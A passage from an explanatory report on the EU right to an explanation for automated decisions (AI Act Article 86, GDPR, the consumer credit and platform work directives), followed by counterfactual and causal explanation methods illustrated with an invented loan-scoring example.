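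BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, argues that such a letter would not be enough. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), it says the explanation should include the system's purpose, the specific data and other inputs used, and how they led to the outcome. BEUC relies on *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because the AI Act and that judgment both use the word "meaningful" and refer to a right to an explanation. It also cites *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court held that people need enough information to decide whether it is worth going to court.

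The shared vocabulary is not conclusive. The Court's reasoning depended on the GDPR right to contest a decision, and the AI Act gives no right to contest a decision or have a human review it. According to recital 171, however, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and those rights can come from other laws. Wendehorst and Dorffner apply this to credit. Under the new consumer credit directive, a lender must not assess creditworthiness using sensitive data such as health records, and must not take information from social networks. The directive also forbids discrimination on a long list of grounds. An applicant cannot tell whether the lender broke any of these rules unless she knows which data it used. This supports BEUC's conclusion on the data even without the comparison with the GDPR.

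BEUC goes further and wants the explanation to let people identify breaches of the AI Act itself, such as biased training data, poor validation or a lack of effective human oversight. The Act's text gives less support for this. The quality of a model's training data is not obviously a main element of a single refusal. Deployers also often do not know about it and would depend on what the provider had disclosed under Article 13.

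### Making deployers comply

Deployers do not yet have official guidance on Article 86. The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 deal with the earlier question of which systems are high-risk, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Seeks Feedback on High-Risk AI Classification Guidelines*. BEUC asked in January 2026 for guidelines on the right itself. Under its proposals, deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that thought it owed no explanation would have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. People dissatisfied with the answer could then complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act nationally.

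Guidelines could recommend all of this, but they could not make unrequested explanations compulsory, because Article 86 gives people only a right "to obtain" an explanation. BEUC seems to recognise the difficulty, since it would consider new legislation if guidelines proved insufficient. Reasoned refusals would probably achieve more than unrequested explanations, because they would require little effort from an honest deployer and give the affected person something definite to challenge.

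A deployer faced with BEUC's list would surely object, as the credit agencies did in *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that this would reveal trade secrets. The objection has force against disclosing model weights or code, but little against telling an applicant that the bank recorded two years in her current job.

Even a clear breach of Article 86 may have few consequences. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching certain listed provisions, which include deployers' main duties in Article 26 but not Article 86. Member states set their own penalty rules for other breaches. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that whether Austria must create a separate penalty for Article 86 depends on how well people can already defend themselves against the decision. They also doubt that the complaint to a market surveillance authority deserves to be called a legal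 remedy.

An applicant could claim compensation, but only for a loss that the missing explanation caused. Wendehorst and Dorffner expect this loss to consist mainly of a worse chance of challenging the decision. For example, if a bank refused an applicant because of a clerk's typing error, the applicant lost a good chance of having the error corrected. But if the refusal was lawful and based on correct figures, she lost nothing that a court could value, even if the bank ignored all her letters. Consumer organisations may be better placed to act, because they can bring collective actions under the AI Act.

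People also need to know that a high-risk system was involved. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell them, and it covers any such system that makes or assists decisions about people, however minor the decision. If a deployer does not tell them but there are objective signs that it used such a system, Wendehorst and Dorffner would require it to give some account of how it reached its decision. They would treat use by most companies in the sector as one such sign. They add that courts should not set this burden too high, because it is hard for a company to prove that it did not use AI.

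### Whether the right already applies

On a plain reading of the timetable, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Digital Omnibus on AI did not postpone it. But the right depends on a "high-risk AI system", and the Omnibus postponed Article 6(2), the rule that gives Annex III systems that status, until December 2027.

An applicant refused credit today could argue that Article 86 already applies, because the legislators reopened the timetable in 2026 and chose not to delay it. Annex III is not in the postponed sections either. A court could read "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III" as just describing the systems on that list, which includes credit scoring.

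The bank would reply that no system is legally high-risk until Article 6 applies. It could add that, on the applicant's reading, Article 86 would oddly cover more systems in 2026 than in 2028, because the exemption for low-risk systems in Article 6(3) is also postponed. The duty to tell people about high-risk systems does not apply yet either, so many of them would have a right to an explanation without any means of knowing it.

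The bank's best argument may be the exemption for systems already in use when the high-risk rules begin, because it could cover every system in use today. If the exemption extends to Article 86, as its wording suggests, no deployer has to give an explanation under that article before December 2027, and a bank that leaves its model unchanged may never have to give one.

The bank has the stronger case, but the question is unsettled. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Clancy and Mills, 2026) reports that a different duty starts in August 2026. That duty, in Article 50, requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system such as a chatbot. For now, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

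### Two references from Sofia

The Sofia District Court has asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 in two disputes, both before the article applied. In the first, *Yettel Bulgaria* (C-806/24), a mobile phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills. According to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025), the customer replied that the company's automatic calculation of fees was a decision-making system under Article 86.

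*Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) sets out the 17 questions the court referred in November 2024. The court asked whether a consumer may learn which algorithm calculates the invoices and what goes into it, and whether a judge may demand the source code and "black box data". It also asked whether Article 86 entitles the customer to have a judge review an automated decision, and whether a customer can be made to pay part of the legal costs when the company explained its algorithm only after suing. Many of the remaining questions concern ordinary contract terms, such as the fee for ending a contract early.

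Billing is a poor test case for Article 86 because Annex III does not list it, and a program that adds up charges by fixed rules may not be an AI system. The Court could also answer the questions about plain language and unfair terms under consumer law, without ruling on the AI Act.

The same court made a second reference in a case between the same parties in July 2025. The Court of Justice rejected it as manifestly inadmissible on 18 December 2025 because the Sofia court had not adequately explained why it needed an answer or how the EU rules related to Bulgarian law. The notice of that order in the Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026), does not list the questions. *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still treated the original reference as pending in May 2026.

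In the other dispute, *DZI* (C-245/25), one insurer is suing another, and the evidence includes a report that an expert prepared with software. MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026) reports that the program simulates a road accident from data the expert enters. Its makers had not intended it for the EU market, so the expert adapted it to European standards. The expert also checked its calculations against professional knowledge.

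EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which lists the case as pending, reduces the ten questions to three issues. One is whether the Act covers software that helps an expert rather than a judge. Annex III includes systems that a judicial authority, or others on its behalf, use to research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar thinks that the Act, read literally, does not cover the expert's software, but points out that the software's errors and bias would end up in the judgment regardless of who ran it. It suggests borrowing the test from SCHUFA and asking whether the court draws strongly on the output.

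The Sofia court also asked whether Article 86 requires the expert to give a full account of the algorithm, including elementary calculations, or only to verify the result. EU Law Radar comments that the first answer would make proprietary software practically unusable in court, while the second would limit explanations to whatever the software's licence allows. Verification alone may not explain the result, because an expert can check a simulation thoroughly and still leave the losing insurer unable to see which assumption about speed or braking decided the case.

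The Sofia court asked whether it may seek an interpretation of rules that do not apply yet, and whether the Act covers legal relationships that began earlier but still have effects. An answer could help with the dispute over the start date, although the court asked before the Omnibus existed. Smith thought that neither reference could succeed on Article 86, "at least not yet", and that both had structural problems besides timing. An obvious one in *DZI* is that Article 86 concerns a decision taken by the deployer, but there the expert used the software and the judge makes the decision.

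### Consumer credit since November 2026

Under Article 86(3), Article 86 applies "only to the extent" that EU law does not "otherwise" provide the same right. This wording allows a partial overlap, so if another law covers the logic of a score but not the system's role in the decision, Article 86 can still require an explanation of that role. In one footnote, BEUC takes the simpler view that the GDPR right displaces Article 86 wherever it applies, but in its main recommendation it treats the laws as complementary.

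Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit is the most useful of the other laws for the refused applicant. Member states had to pass laws implementing it by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans up to €100,000 but not mortgages.

Article 18 of the directive applies when a creditworthiness assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". This condition is much easier to meet than those in Article 22 GDPR or Article 86, because it applies regardless of whether a human took part, how much the score counted or whether the program is an AI system. The invented bank's formula would qualify even if staff had chosen the weights and a loan officer had carefully reviewed every file.

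The applicant can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The GDPR provisions do not mention risks. The directive does not define them, but the word could well cover a model's known weaknesses. The bank might therefore have to tell the nurse with fifteen years at another hospital that its formula ignores earlier jobs. The "effects on the decision" are close to what Article 86 calls the role of the system, so Article 86 adds little for an ordinary consumer loan.

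The applicant can also express her point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive classes all of this as "human intervention", so a person must be involved in giving the explanation. It does not set a deadline for the review or require a different employee to carry it out, so the officer who refused the loan could also reconsider it, perhaps using the same score.

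A lender must give the consumer some information without being asked. If it refuses her application, it must tell her without delay. If it used automated processing, it must also tell her so and inform her of her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Under Article 19, if the refusal was based on a search of a credit database, the lender must give her the search result, the details of the database and the categories of data it took into account.

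Member states have to turn a directive into national law. If a country has not done so, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a credit applicant cannot enforce the directive itself against a private bank. Austria was still rewriting its consumer credit act when Wendehorst and Dorffner described the planned rules in 2025. They think national credit laws based on the EU directives probably also provide the legal authorisation that Article 22 GDPR requires for an automated credit check.

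### Suspended platform workers

A delivery app may suspend a courier's account, cutting off her income at once, because a program has flagged her late deliveries as fraud. Article 86 could apply because Annex III covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers, but Directive (EU) 2024/2831 on platform work gives her more protection. Its rules on automated systems cover self-employed workers as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement it.

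Article 9 requires the platform to explain its systems to workers by their first working day. It must tell them what kinds of decision the systems take or support, which main parameters they use and how important each parameter is. It must also disclose its grounds for suspending accounts or refusing payment. The directive thus entitles workers to know the relative importance of the parameters, whereas *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* left open whether the GDPR gives that right.

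Article 10, on oversight, requires the platform to evaluate the effects of its systems on workers at least every two years, with the workers' representatives taking part. The platform must have enough trained staff with the authority to override automated decisions, and it may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. If the program suspended the courier's account by itself, the platform acted unlawfully, even if it explains the reasons well.

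Article 11 of the Platform Work Directive gives people who work through a digital platform the right to an explanation, without undue delay, of any decision that an automated system took or supported. They can discuss the facts and reasons with a contact person at the platform. If the platform suspends their account, it must also give them written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. If they ask for a review, the platform must send a precise and substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, pay compensation. Article 11 does not cover self-employed people who legally count as "business users" of a platform, but a 2019 EU regulation gives them a right to a statement of reasons.

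These duties are far more precise than those in Article 86. They set deadlines, so a courier can tell when the platform has broken the law, whereas Article 86 does not say when a bank must reply to an applicant. As with consumer credit, however, a courier in a country that missed the deadline for transposing the directive cannot enforce it directly against a private company.

### Decisions by EU bodies

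The Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has the same legal force as the EU treaties, gives everyone a right to good administration in Article 41. This right requires EU institutions, bodies and agencies to give reasons for their decisions. If an EU agency used a program to rank job candidates and rejected one of them, it would owe that person reasons whether or not the program was high-risk. Under the Court's settled case law, the explanation must show the authority's reasoning clearly enough for the person to decide whether to challenge the decision and for a court to review it.

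"The system ranked you 41st" would not meet that standard, because it gives a result without a reason. But the duty concerns the reasons for the decision and does not specifically require the agency to disclose what part a program played. Article 86 could still require that disclosure.

Article 41 binds only EU bodies. A national welfare office that rejects a claim must give reasons under national administrative law and, when it applies EU rules, under a general principle of EU law. Job applicants at private companies have neither protection. When software ranks their applications and a recruiter makes a real choice among them, the GDPR may not help, and neither directive covers them. These applicants have the most to gain from Article 86, so the uncertainty over when it starts to apply affects them most.

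| Rule | Who can use it | What the decision-maker must tell them | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15(1)(h) GDPR | Applicant or worker, if the decision was solely automated (perhaps in other cases too) | On request: the procedure and principles applied to their data and how these led to the result | Yes, under Article 22(3), if the decision relied on a contract or consent |
| Article 86 AI Act | Applicant or worker, if the decision was based on an Annex III system; effect before December 2027 disputed | On request: the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | No |
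| Article 18, consumer credit directive | Applicant, if the assessment involved automated processing of personal data | With the refusal: that the assessment was automated, the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. On request: the logic, risks and effects of the processing | Yes, with no deadline |
| Articles 9 to 11, platform work directive | Worker, if an automated system took or supported the decision | In advance: the main parameters, their importance and the grounds for suspension. By the day of the suspension: written reasons. Afterwards: an explanation and a contact person | Yes, with a written reply within two weeks |
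| Article 41 of the Charter | Anyone about whom an EU body takes a decision, with or without AI | The reasons for the decision | Not in Article 41 itself |

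## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the result

EU rules on explanations do not prescribe a method for producing one. A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have given a different result. It is the method closest to having a court's approval, because paragraph 62 of *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes much the same thing. It also suits banks, because a bank can produce a counterfactual for any model it can run, however complex, without disclosing the model.

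*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed the method with the GDPR in mind. Wachter and Mittelstadt had just argued that the regulation gave people no right to an explanation, but the paper recommended that organisations provide counterfactuals anyway, for favourable decisions as well as refusals, and whether or not a human took part. In its main example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

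### The nearest input that gets the loan

Many different changes would have got the invented bank's applicant her loan, so the method needs a rule for picking one. Wachter and colleagues pick the input closest to the person's own that gets the desired output. Call the applicant's facts x, a candidate set of facts x′, the model f and the desired output y′. A computer then searches for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

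λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is the loss, which measures how far the candidate's output is from the target. The term d is the distance between the candidate and the applicant's actual facts. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance.

Income and debt are measured in thousands of euros and time in the job is measured in years, so the distance has to put them on one scale. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation (MAD) and add up the results. The MAD is the median gap between an applicant's value and the median value, so a change counts as small if applicants commonly differ by that much. Suppose the MAD among the bank's applicants is 10 for income, 2 for years in the job and 4 for debt. The applicant could have reached the threshold of 20 in these ways.

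| Change | New score | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 30 to 44 | 22 + 4 − 6 = 20 | 14/10 = 1.4 |
| Years in job from 2 to 5.5 | 15 + 11 − 6 = 20 | 3.5/2 = 1.75 |
| Debt from 6 to 0 and income from 30 to 32 | 16 + 4 − 0 = 20 | 6/4 + 2/10 = 1.7 |

Cutting the debt alone would not change the result, because the debt would have to fall to minus one thousand euros. The nearest counterfactual is an income of 44.

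The search finds that answer only if λ is high enough. With a λ of 0.01, the sum is smallest if nothing changes at all. With 0.1, the search stops at an income of 42, which scores 19 and would bring another refusal. With 10, it reaches 43.98. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise λ until the output is close enough to the target. (Many later papers attach the weight to the distance instead, so a high value there favours small changes.)

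Adding up the changes without squaring them tends to leave most inputs unchanged. If the bank squared each scaled change first, the nearest answer would be an income of about 36, three years in the job and a debt of about 4. That also scores 20, but the applicant would have to change three things instead of one.

Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They looked for the changes that would give each of five students an average prediction. A squared distance with no adjustment for spread gave one student an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another −1.6, both impossible. The distance in the table above changed the exam scores but not the earlier grades. For the two black students, it also changed their race to white.

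### Ruling out impossible and unhelpful answers

The formula allows a negative debt, so later methods add constraints. One requires the changed facts to be plausible, meaning that a real person could have them. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) describes a version in which a second function labels each candidate plausible or implausible, and the search may return only plausible ones.

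Another constraint is actionability, which requires that the person affected could make the change. An otherwise identical applicant who is ten years younger is plausible, but no applicant can become younger. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) presents DiCE, a program that lets users set a permitted range for each input or list the inputs that may change. DiCE is also designed to change few inputs, a property called sparsity. After the search, it resets numerical inputs that changed only slightly to their original values, as long as doing so doesn't undo the new result.

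The main purpose of DiCE is diversity. It returns several counterfactuals at once, so that a person who cannot earn more might find another option on the list. It searches for the set that makes this sum smallest:

average loss + λ₁ × average distance from the person − λ₂ × diversity

Diversity is the determinant of a grid of numbers in which the entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + distance)², which is 0 if they are identical and 0.75 if they are one unit apart. Because the formula subtracts diversity, sets of near-duplicates do badly.

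Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets, including one of loans from the American lender LendingClub. Even with ten counterfactuals per person, nearly all were distinct and produced the desired result, while methods without the diversity term returned more duplicates and failures. On the loan data, numerical inputs varied up to eleven times as much with DiCE as with the other methods. However, DiCE's counterfactuals differed more from the person's actual data. Some were also useless as advice. One counterfactual for a higher income included getting married, and one for bail changed the defendant's race.

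### What no method can guarantee

A bank can check that a counterfactual is true of its model by running the model once on the changed facts. To show that it is the nearest counterfactual, the bank has to rule out every nearer one. Artelt and colleagues collected the known results on how hard this is. It is easy for a single linear formula, like the invented bank's, and for a single decision tree. For common neural networks and models that combine many trees, it is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case almost certainly does not exist.

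Artelt and colleagues also proved that even a nearly optimal answer is hard to guarantee. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no fast algorithm can guarantee a value of the Wachter formula within even an enormous multiple of the best one. The proof covers simple neural networks, combinations of decision trees, and models that compare a case with its nearest neighbours, all with yes-or-no inputs. These are worst-case results, and the question is largely open for continuous inputs such as income. They accept that approximate searches often give useful answers. A bank with a model of 500 trees can still truthfully write that an income of 44 would have been enough, but it should not add that this was the smallest possible change.

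*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) lists nine desirable properties of a method and proves that seven combinations of them are impossible. For example, a method cannot always give an answer if it must use only values that the person does not already have and guarantee that those values change the result whatever the other inputs are. An income of 44 does not guarantee approval, because an applicant with a debt of 20 would still be refused. If debts at the bank never exceeded 50, an income of 140 would guarantee approval (70 + 0 − 50 = 20), but telling the applicant this would hardly help her.

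Amgoud and Cooper distinguish five types of counterfactual and show that nearly all existing methods produce just one, which they call "credulous". It describes a change that would alter the result if everything else stayed the same. A letter that omits this condition overstates what the method shows. Another type picks out a fact about the person such that any change to it would alter the result. Amgoud and Cooper think readers would prefer this type because it is short, but often no such fact exists. The applicant's income of 30 is not such a fact, because the bank would also refuse her at 31.

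### What readers learn from counterfactuals

Only 7% of papers proposing a counterfactual method include any evaluation with users, according to a count cited in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026). Mothilal and colleagues, for instance, used a simple program in place of a human reader.

Röber and colleagues tested whether ranges help more than single values. For the loan applicant, the ranges might be an income of 46 to 50, a debt of 4 to 7 and at least two years in the job. Every combination within those limits scores 20 or more, so she could see how much her figures can vary.

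In the experiment, 236 people recruited online estimated Dutch house prices with help from a model. Each person received either no explanation or one of three kinds: feature attributions (numbers dividing the prediction among the inputs), counterfactuals with single values, or counterfactuals with ranges. In the first 20 rounds, participants saw the model's prediction and any explanation, then estimated the true price. In the next 20, they estimated both the true price and the model's prediction before seeing either. In the last 30, they chose between relying on the model and relying on themselves, and in half of these rounds three of the house's ten features were hidden.

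In the first part, only ranges produced a statistically significant reduction in error compared with no explanation. They reduced error by 0.16 on the study's standardised scale, compared with 0.12 for single values and 0.10 for feature attributions. In the second part, no group predicted the model better than another. In the third, people who had seen ranges chose the model more often than the control group did, but only when all the features were visible.

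Röber and colleagues found a significant difference only between ranges and no explanation, not between the types of explanation, so their conclusion that ranges are clearly superior is too strong. The second part of the study matters most for a refused applicant, because she needs to predict how the model would treat different facts, and none of the explanations helped participants do that. The participants were also guessing the prices of strangers' houses, and someone whose own loan was at stake might read an explanation more carefully.

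Röber and colleagues review earlier studies of single-value counterfactuals. Some found that people performed better with these explanations and others found no improvement, but people more consistently reported being satisfied. They may therefore feel better informed than they are, as Metikoš feared.

### The Court's wording and the three purposes

Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that counterfactuals do more than the GDPR requires, but they relied on a narrow reading of Article 15 that the Court of Justice has since rejected. Controllers must now explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. The researchers themselves conceded that counterfactuals "do not attempt to convey the logic involved", which is evidence against using them to meet this requirement.

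A letter that said only "an income of 44 would have been enough" would probably not be a legally sufficient explanation, because it leaves out the applicant's debt and her time in the job. A letter that also gave the figure of 5.5 years, and warned that clearing the debt would not be enough alone, would come much closer, because it would mention all three inputs and show that 14,000 euros of income has the same effect on the result as three and a half years in the job. With hundreds of inputs, no short set of counterfactuals could cover them all, and the bank would have to describe the procedure in some other way. No set of counterfactuals would cover the risks of the processing, which the consumer credit directive requires an explanation to include, or the role of the AI system under Article 86.

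How useful a counterfactual is to someone contesting a decision depends on which one the bank sends. If a clerk had typed two years instead of six, the figure of 5.5 years would expose the error, but the income figure would not. The method is well suited to finding such mistakes because correcting a typing error changes no other fact. Wachter and colleagues gave this as one reason for treating the inputs as independent.

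In real life, one change rarely happens alone. Someone who takes a better-paid job also starts again at zero years in it, so advice on reapplying has to account for the other effects of what the person does. Counterfactuals are still more useful for this than a list of inputs, because they show how large a change would have been needed, so the applicant would at least learn that a small pay rise is no reason to reapply.

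Counterfactual explanations offer the bank's overseer very little. For the nurse whose fifteen years at another hospital do not count, the counterfactual would still be an income of 44, as it would for anyone else with the same three figures. The search for a counterfactual varies only the inputs the model already has, so it cannot reveal that an input is missing.

### A free choice among true statements

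The formula gives an answer only after someone has chosen how to measure distance. If that measure uses the MAD, the answer can change when the bank's other customers change, even if the model and the applicant stay the same.

| MAD of income, years and debt | Distance: income to 44 | Distance: years to 5.5 | Distance: debt to 0, income to 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 4 | **1.4** | 1.75 | 1.7 |
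| 10, 5, 4 | 1.4 | **0.7** | 1.7 |
| 10, 2, 10 | 1.4 | 1.75 | **0.8** |

Each row gives a different nearest answer (in bold), and none takes into account what this applicant would find easiest. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that such scales are arbitrary from her point of view. They would prefer to measure a change by how much money, effort or time it would take her. They also point out that choosing which change to report gives the lender power. If different changes lead to different interest rates, the lender could report the one that leads to the most profitable loan. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) warns that outright manipulation is also possible.

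Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several counterfactuals and never claimed that one was best. DiCE automates this and lets people state their preferences. Barocas and colleagues reply that each additional counterfactual makes the model easier to reconstruct, so firms will resist providing them. At the invented bank, an applicant who knows that she was seven points short, and that the score is a simple weighted sum, can work out the weights on income (7/14 = 0.5) and years (7/3.5 = 2) from only two counterfactuals. In the EU, however, a lender's claim of trade secrecy does not settle what it must disclose.

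Barocas and colleagues want lenders, at a minimum, to disclose how they generate their explanations. Disclosure would cost little and let a regulator check whether a lender had changed the distance measure to suit itself. The researchers also suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the one lawyers owe their clients.

### Reasons and discrimination

A counterfactual does not tell the applicant what counted most against her. US credit law, by contrast, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark. If these people average an income of 32, five years in the job and a debt of 5, the applicant scores one point less than they do on income, one less on debt and six less on years in the job. The principal reason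 is therefore her short time in the job, while the nearest counterfactual (with the first set of MADs) changes only her income.

Neither statement explains why time in the current job should matter or why the threshold is 20. Defenders of counterfactuals can point out that people often do not need a justification to challenge an error in the data, such as a wrong income figure. But the nurse and the parent returning to work do need one, because they object to the rule itself. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system works, and they want research on fuller explanations to continue.

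Discrimination is a harder problem because a counterfactual can mislead people about it. In the law-school example, the changes for the two black students showed that the network used race. The changes for the three white students did not involve race, although the same network had assessed them. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Barocas and colleagues add that a method that looks for easy changes may lead people to blame something they can control when the decision depended on something they cannot change.

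Limiting explanations to changes a person can make worsens this problem. If a bank sets its program never to vary sex or ethnic origin, its letters will contain only advice that people can follow, but they can never reveal that the model used either characteristic. Mothilal and colleagues say that applicants can hold constant the inputs they cannot change, while auditors can let those inputs vary to look for bias. An applicant who suspects discrimination would also need an explanation that lets them vary.

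Wachter and colleagues also doubt that any explanation of a single decision can expose systematic bias, and they recommend large-scale statistical analysis instead. This is a good defence of counterfactual explanations against other kinds of explanation, but it does not justify a bank relying on them alone.

### Assumptions about the applicant and the model

The other assumptions that Barocas and colleagues identify concern what happens after the letter arrives. A bank may treat an extra $5,000 of income and six more months in a job as alternatives. If the applicant would have to do six months of exhausting work to get the raise, waiting is better. If she needs credit now and can get a better-paid job at once, only the extra income would help her. Following the advice could also affect other parts of her life, since by staying in her job she could miss out on health insurance that a new employer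 offers.

The bank could give better advice if it knew about her health, family and plans, but collecting that information to support her autonomy would invade her privacy. Letting her explore the options herself avoids this problem. Barocas and colleagues mention tools that let people try out changes and see the effect, though these again make the model easier to copy.

Counterfactuals also assume that moving towards the suggested value helps. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waited too long would no longer benefit. Stating the range would show her the upper limit, and lenders can also build models in which increasing a favourable factor never lowers the score. When the outcome is an interest rate rather than a yes or no, the bank has to say which rate the suggested change would obtain, because a borrower who wants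 only a cheap loan is not helped by learning how to get an expensive one.

Finally, the model may have changed by the time she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to honour its counterfactual for a fixed period. The lender would bear the risk of a recession or of new evidence about who repays, and would probably offer only short periods or cautious targets. The GDPR does not require such a promise. Without one, "an income of 44 would have been enough" describes only the decision the bank has already made, and an applicant who spends two years reaching 44 has no claim to the loan.

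## Causal explanations: what would happen if the person acted

The loan applicant might well read "an income of 44 would have been enough" as advice. Suppose her employer will not raise her pay, so she finds a new job that pays 44 and reapplies at once. She now has zero years in her job, so her score is 22 + 0 − 6 = 16. The bank refuses her again, although what it told her was true. With the new job, she would have needed an income of 52 (26 + 0 − 6 = 20).

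The bank's statement described what the model would have done if one input had been different, but taking a new job changes two of the model's inputs. The bank can find out which inputs caused the refusal just by running its model. To predict what would happen if the applicant took a particular step, it also needs information about jobs, pay and debts that the model doesn't contain.

### Which inputs caused the refusal

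An actual cause is something that helped bring about one particular event. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (2026) applies this idea to models that sort cases into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Like the search for counterfactuals, the method changes input values and checks whether the output changes.

The applicant's income is a cause in the simplest sense, because changing it alone could have reversed the refusal. Her debt is a cause in a weaker sense. Clearing it alone would have raised her score only to 19, but if her income had been 32, clearing the debt would have turned a refusal (16 + 4 − 6 = 14) into an approval (16 + 4 − 0 = 20). A common measure of an input's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of other inputs that have to change first. Income and years in the job each get 1, and debt gets 1/2. From a letter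 giving these results, she would learn that her debt contributed to the refusal.

Actual causes are much harder to find in larger models. According to *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025), the few existing methods either handle narrow classes of model or find only the smallest causes. Reasonable definitions of a cause can also identify different causes for the same decision. In *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, Mahale (2026) simulated a system that reaches a decision in four steps. Only two affect the result, one that retrieves information and a later one that acts on it. A rule that selects the point where the outcome became inevitable picked the later step in all 60 runs, while a rule that selects the step whose own choice made the most difference picked the retrieval step in 52. Mahale considers both answers defensible, so a company that names a cause has to say which definition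 it used.

### Structural causal models

To predict the effect of an action, one needs a structural causal model. It has an equation for each variable of interest, which gives the variable's value in terms of whatever directly affects it. Background factors that the model does not explain can also enter the equations. For the applicant, one equation might be:

years in job = 0 if she has just changed jobs, otherwise the time since she started

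The equation works in one direction only. Changing jobs resets her years in the job to zero, but a clerk entering 0 for those years does not change her job. The equation also includes the change of job, which is not an input to the bank's scoring model.

An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a fixed value and leaving the other equations unchanged. This differs from observing that the variable has that value. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines a bank where people with very large savings rent a safety-deposit box. Every applicant with a box gets a loan, so a model could learn to predict approval from the box, but this does not show that renting one would help an applicant get a loan.

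The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out three steps for working out what would have happened to a particular person. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) applies them to a loan applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and approves the loan if the total reaches $225,000. This applicant's total is $200,000. People in the example save 30% of their salary, so the balance is 0.3 × salary plus a background amount. Pearl's steps can be used to work out whether a salary of $85,000 would have been enough.

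1. Infer the background facts. Thirty percent of $75,000 is $22,500, so the other $2,500 came from somewhere else.
2. Change the variable by setting the salary to $85,000.
3. Recompute everything that depends on it. The balance becomes $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and the total is $85,000 + $140,000 = $225,000.

The lender would have approved the loan. A counterfactual that left the balance unchanged would have required a salary of $100,000. Ignoring causal links can therefore lead to advice that requires too much change, as here, or too little, as with the new job.

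### Searching for an action

Wachter and colleagues' method searches for the nearest set of facts that the model would approve. Karimi and colleagues search for the cheapest action instead:

choose the action A with the lowest cost, such that the model approves the person's facts after A

Pearl's three steps give the facts that would hold after action A is taken. Karimi and colleagues proved that the best action found this way never requires more effort than one copied from a counterfactual. They also showed that copying a counterfactual is guaranteed to work only if the variables the person changes do not affect any other inputs.

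Karimi and colleagues compared the two approaches on 50 people whom a model had rated as poor risks, using German credit data. Actions copied from counterfactuals took on average 39% more effort than those chosen by the causal method with one type of model, and 65% more with another. For a man of 32, the counterfactual method recommended waiting six years. The causal method recommended waiting one year and asking for a loan 800 smaller, which would also shorten the repayment period. But Karimi and colleagues estimated the causal equations from the data and then treated them as correct. The percentages therefore measure how much effort causal knowledge could save if the equations were right, not whether real applicants who followed the advice would have got their loans.

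The method can also distinguish things people can change directly from things that change only as a result of something else. For example, a person cannot set their own credit rating but can raise it by saving more. Karimi and colleagues mention that taking a better-paid job changes income and length of employment together, but they leave such cases for later work. One way to handle this example is to treat the job change as a separate variable, as in the equation above.

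The method's main weakness is that it needs the true causal model, which Karimi and colleagues admit is rarely available. They argue, however, that every recommendation to act relies on causal assumptions. A bank that takes its advice directly from a counterfactual explanation assumes that income, years in the job and debt do not affect one another, or that the applicant can change one and keep the others fixed without effort. The bank may not have a better causal model, but these assumptions are wrong for anyone who has to change jobs to earn more, because changing jobs resets their years in the job.

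### What has to stay the same

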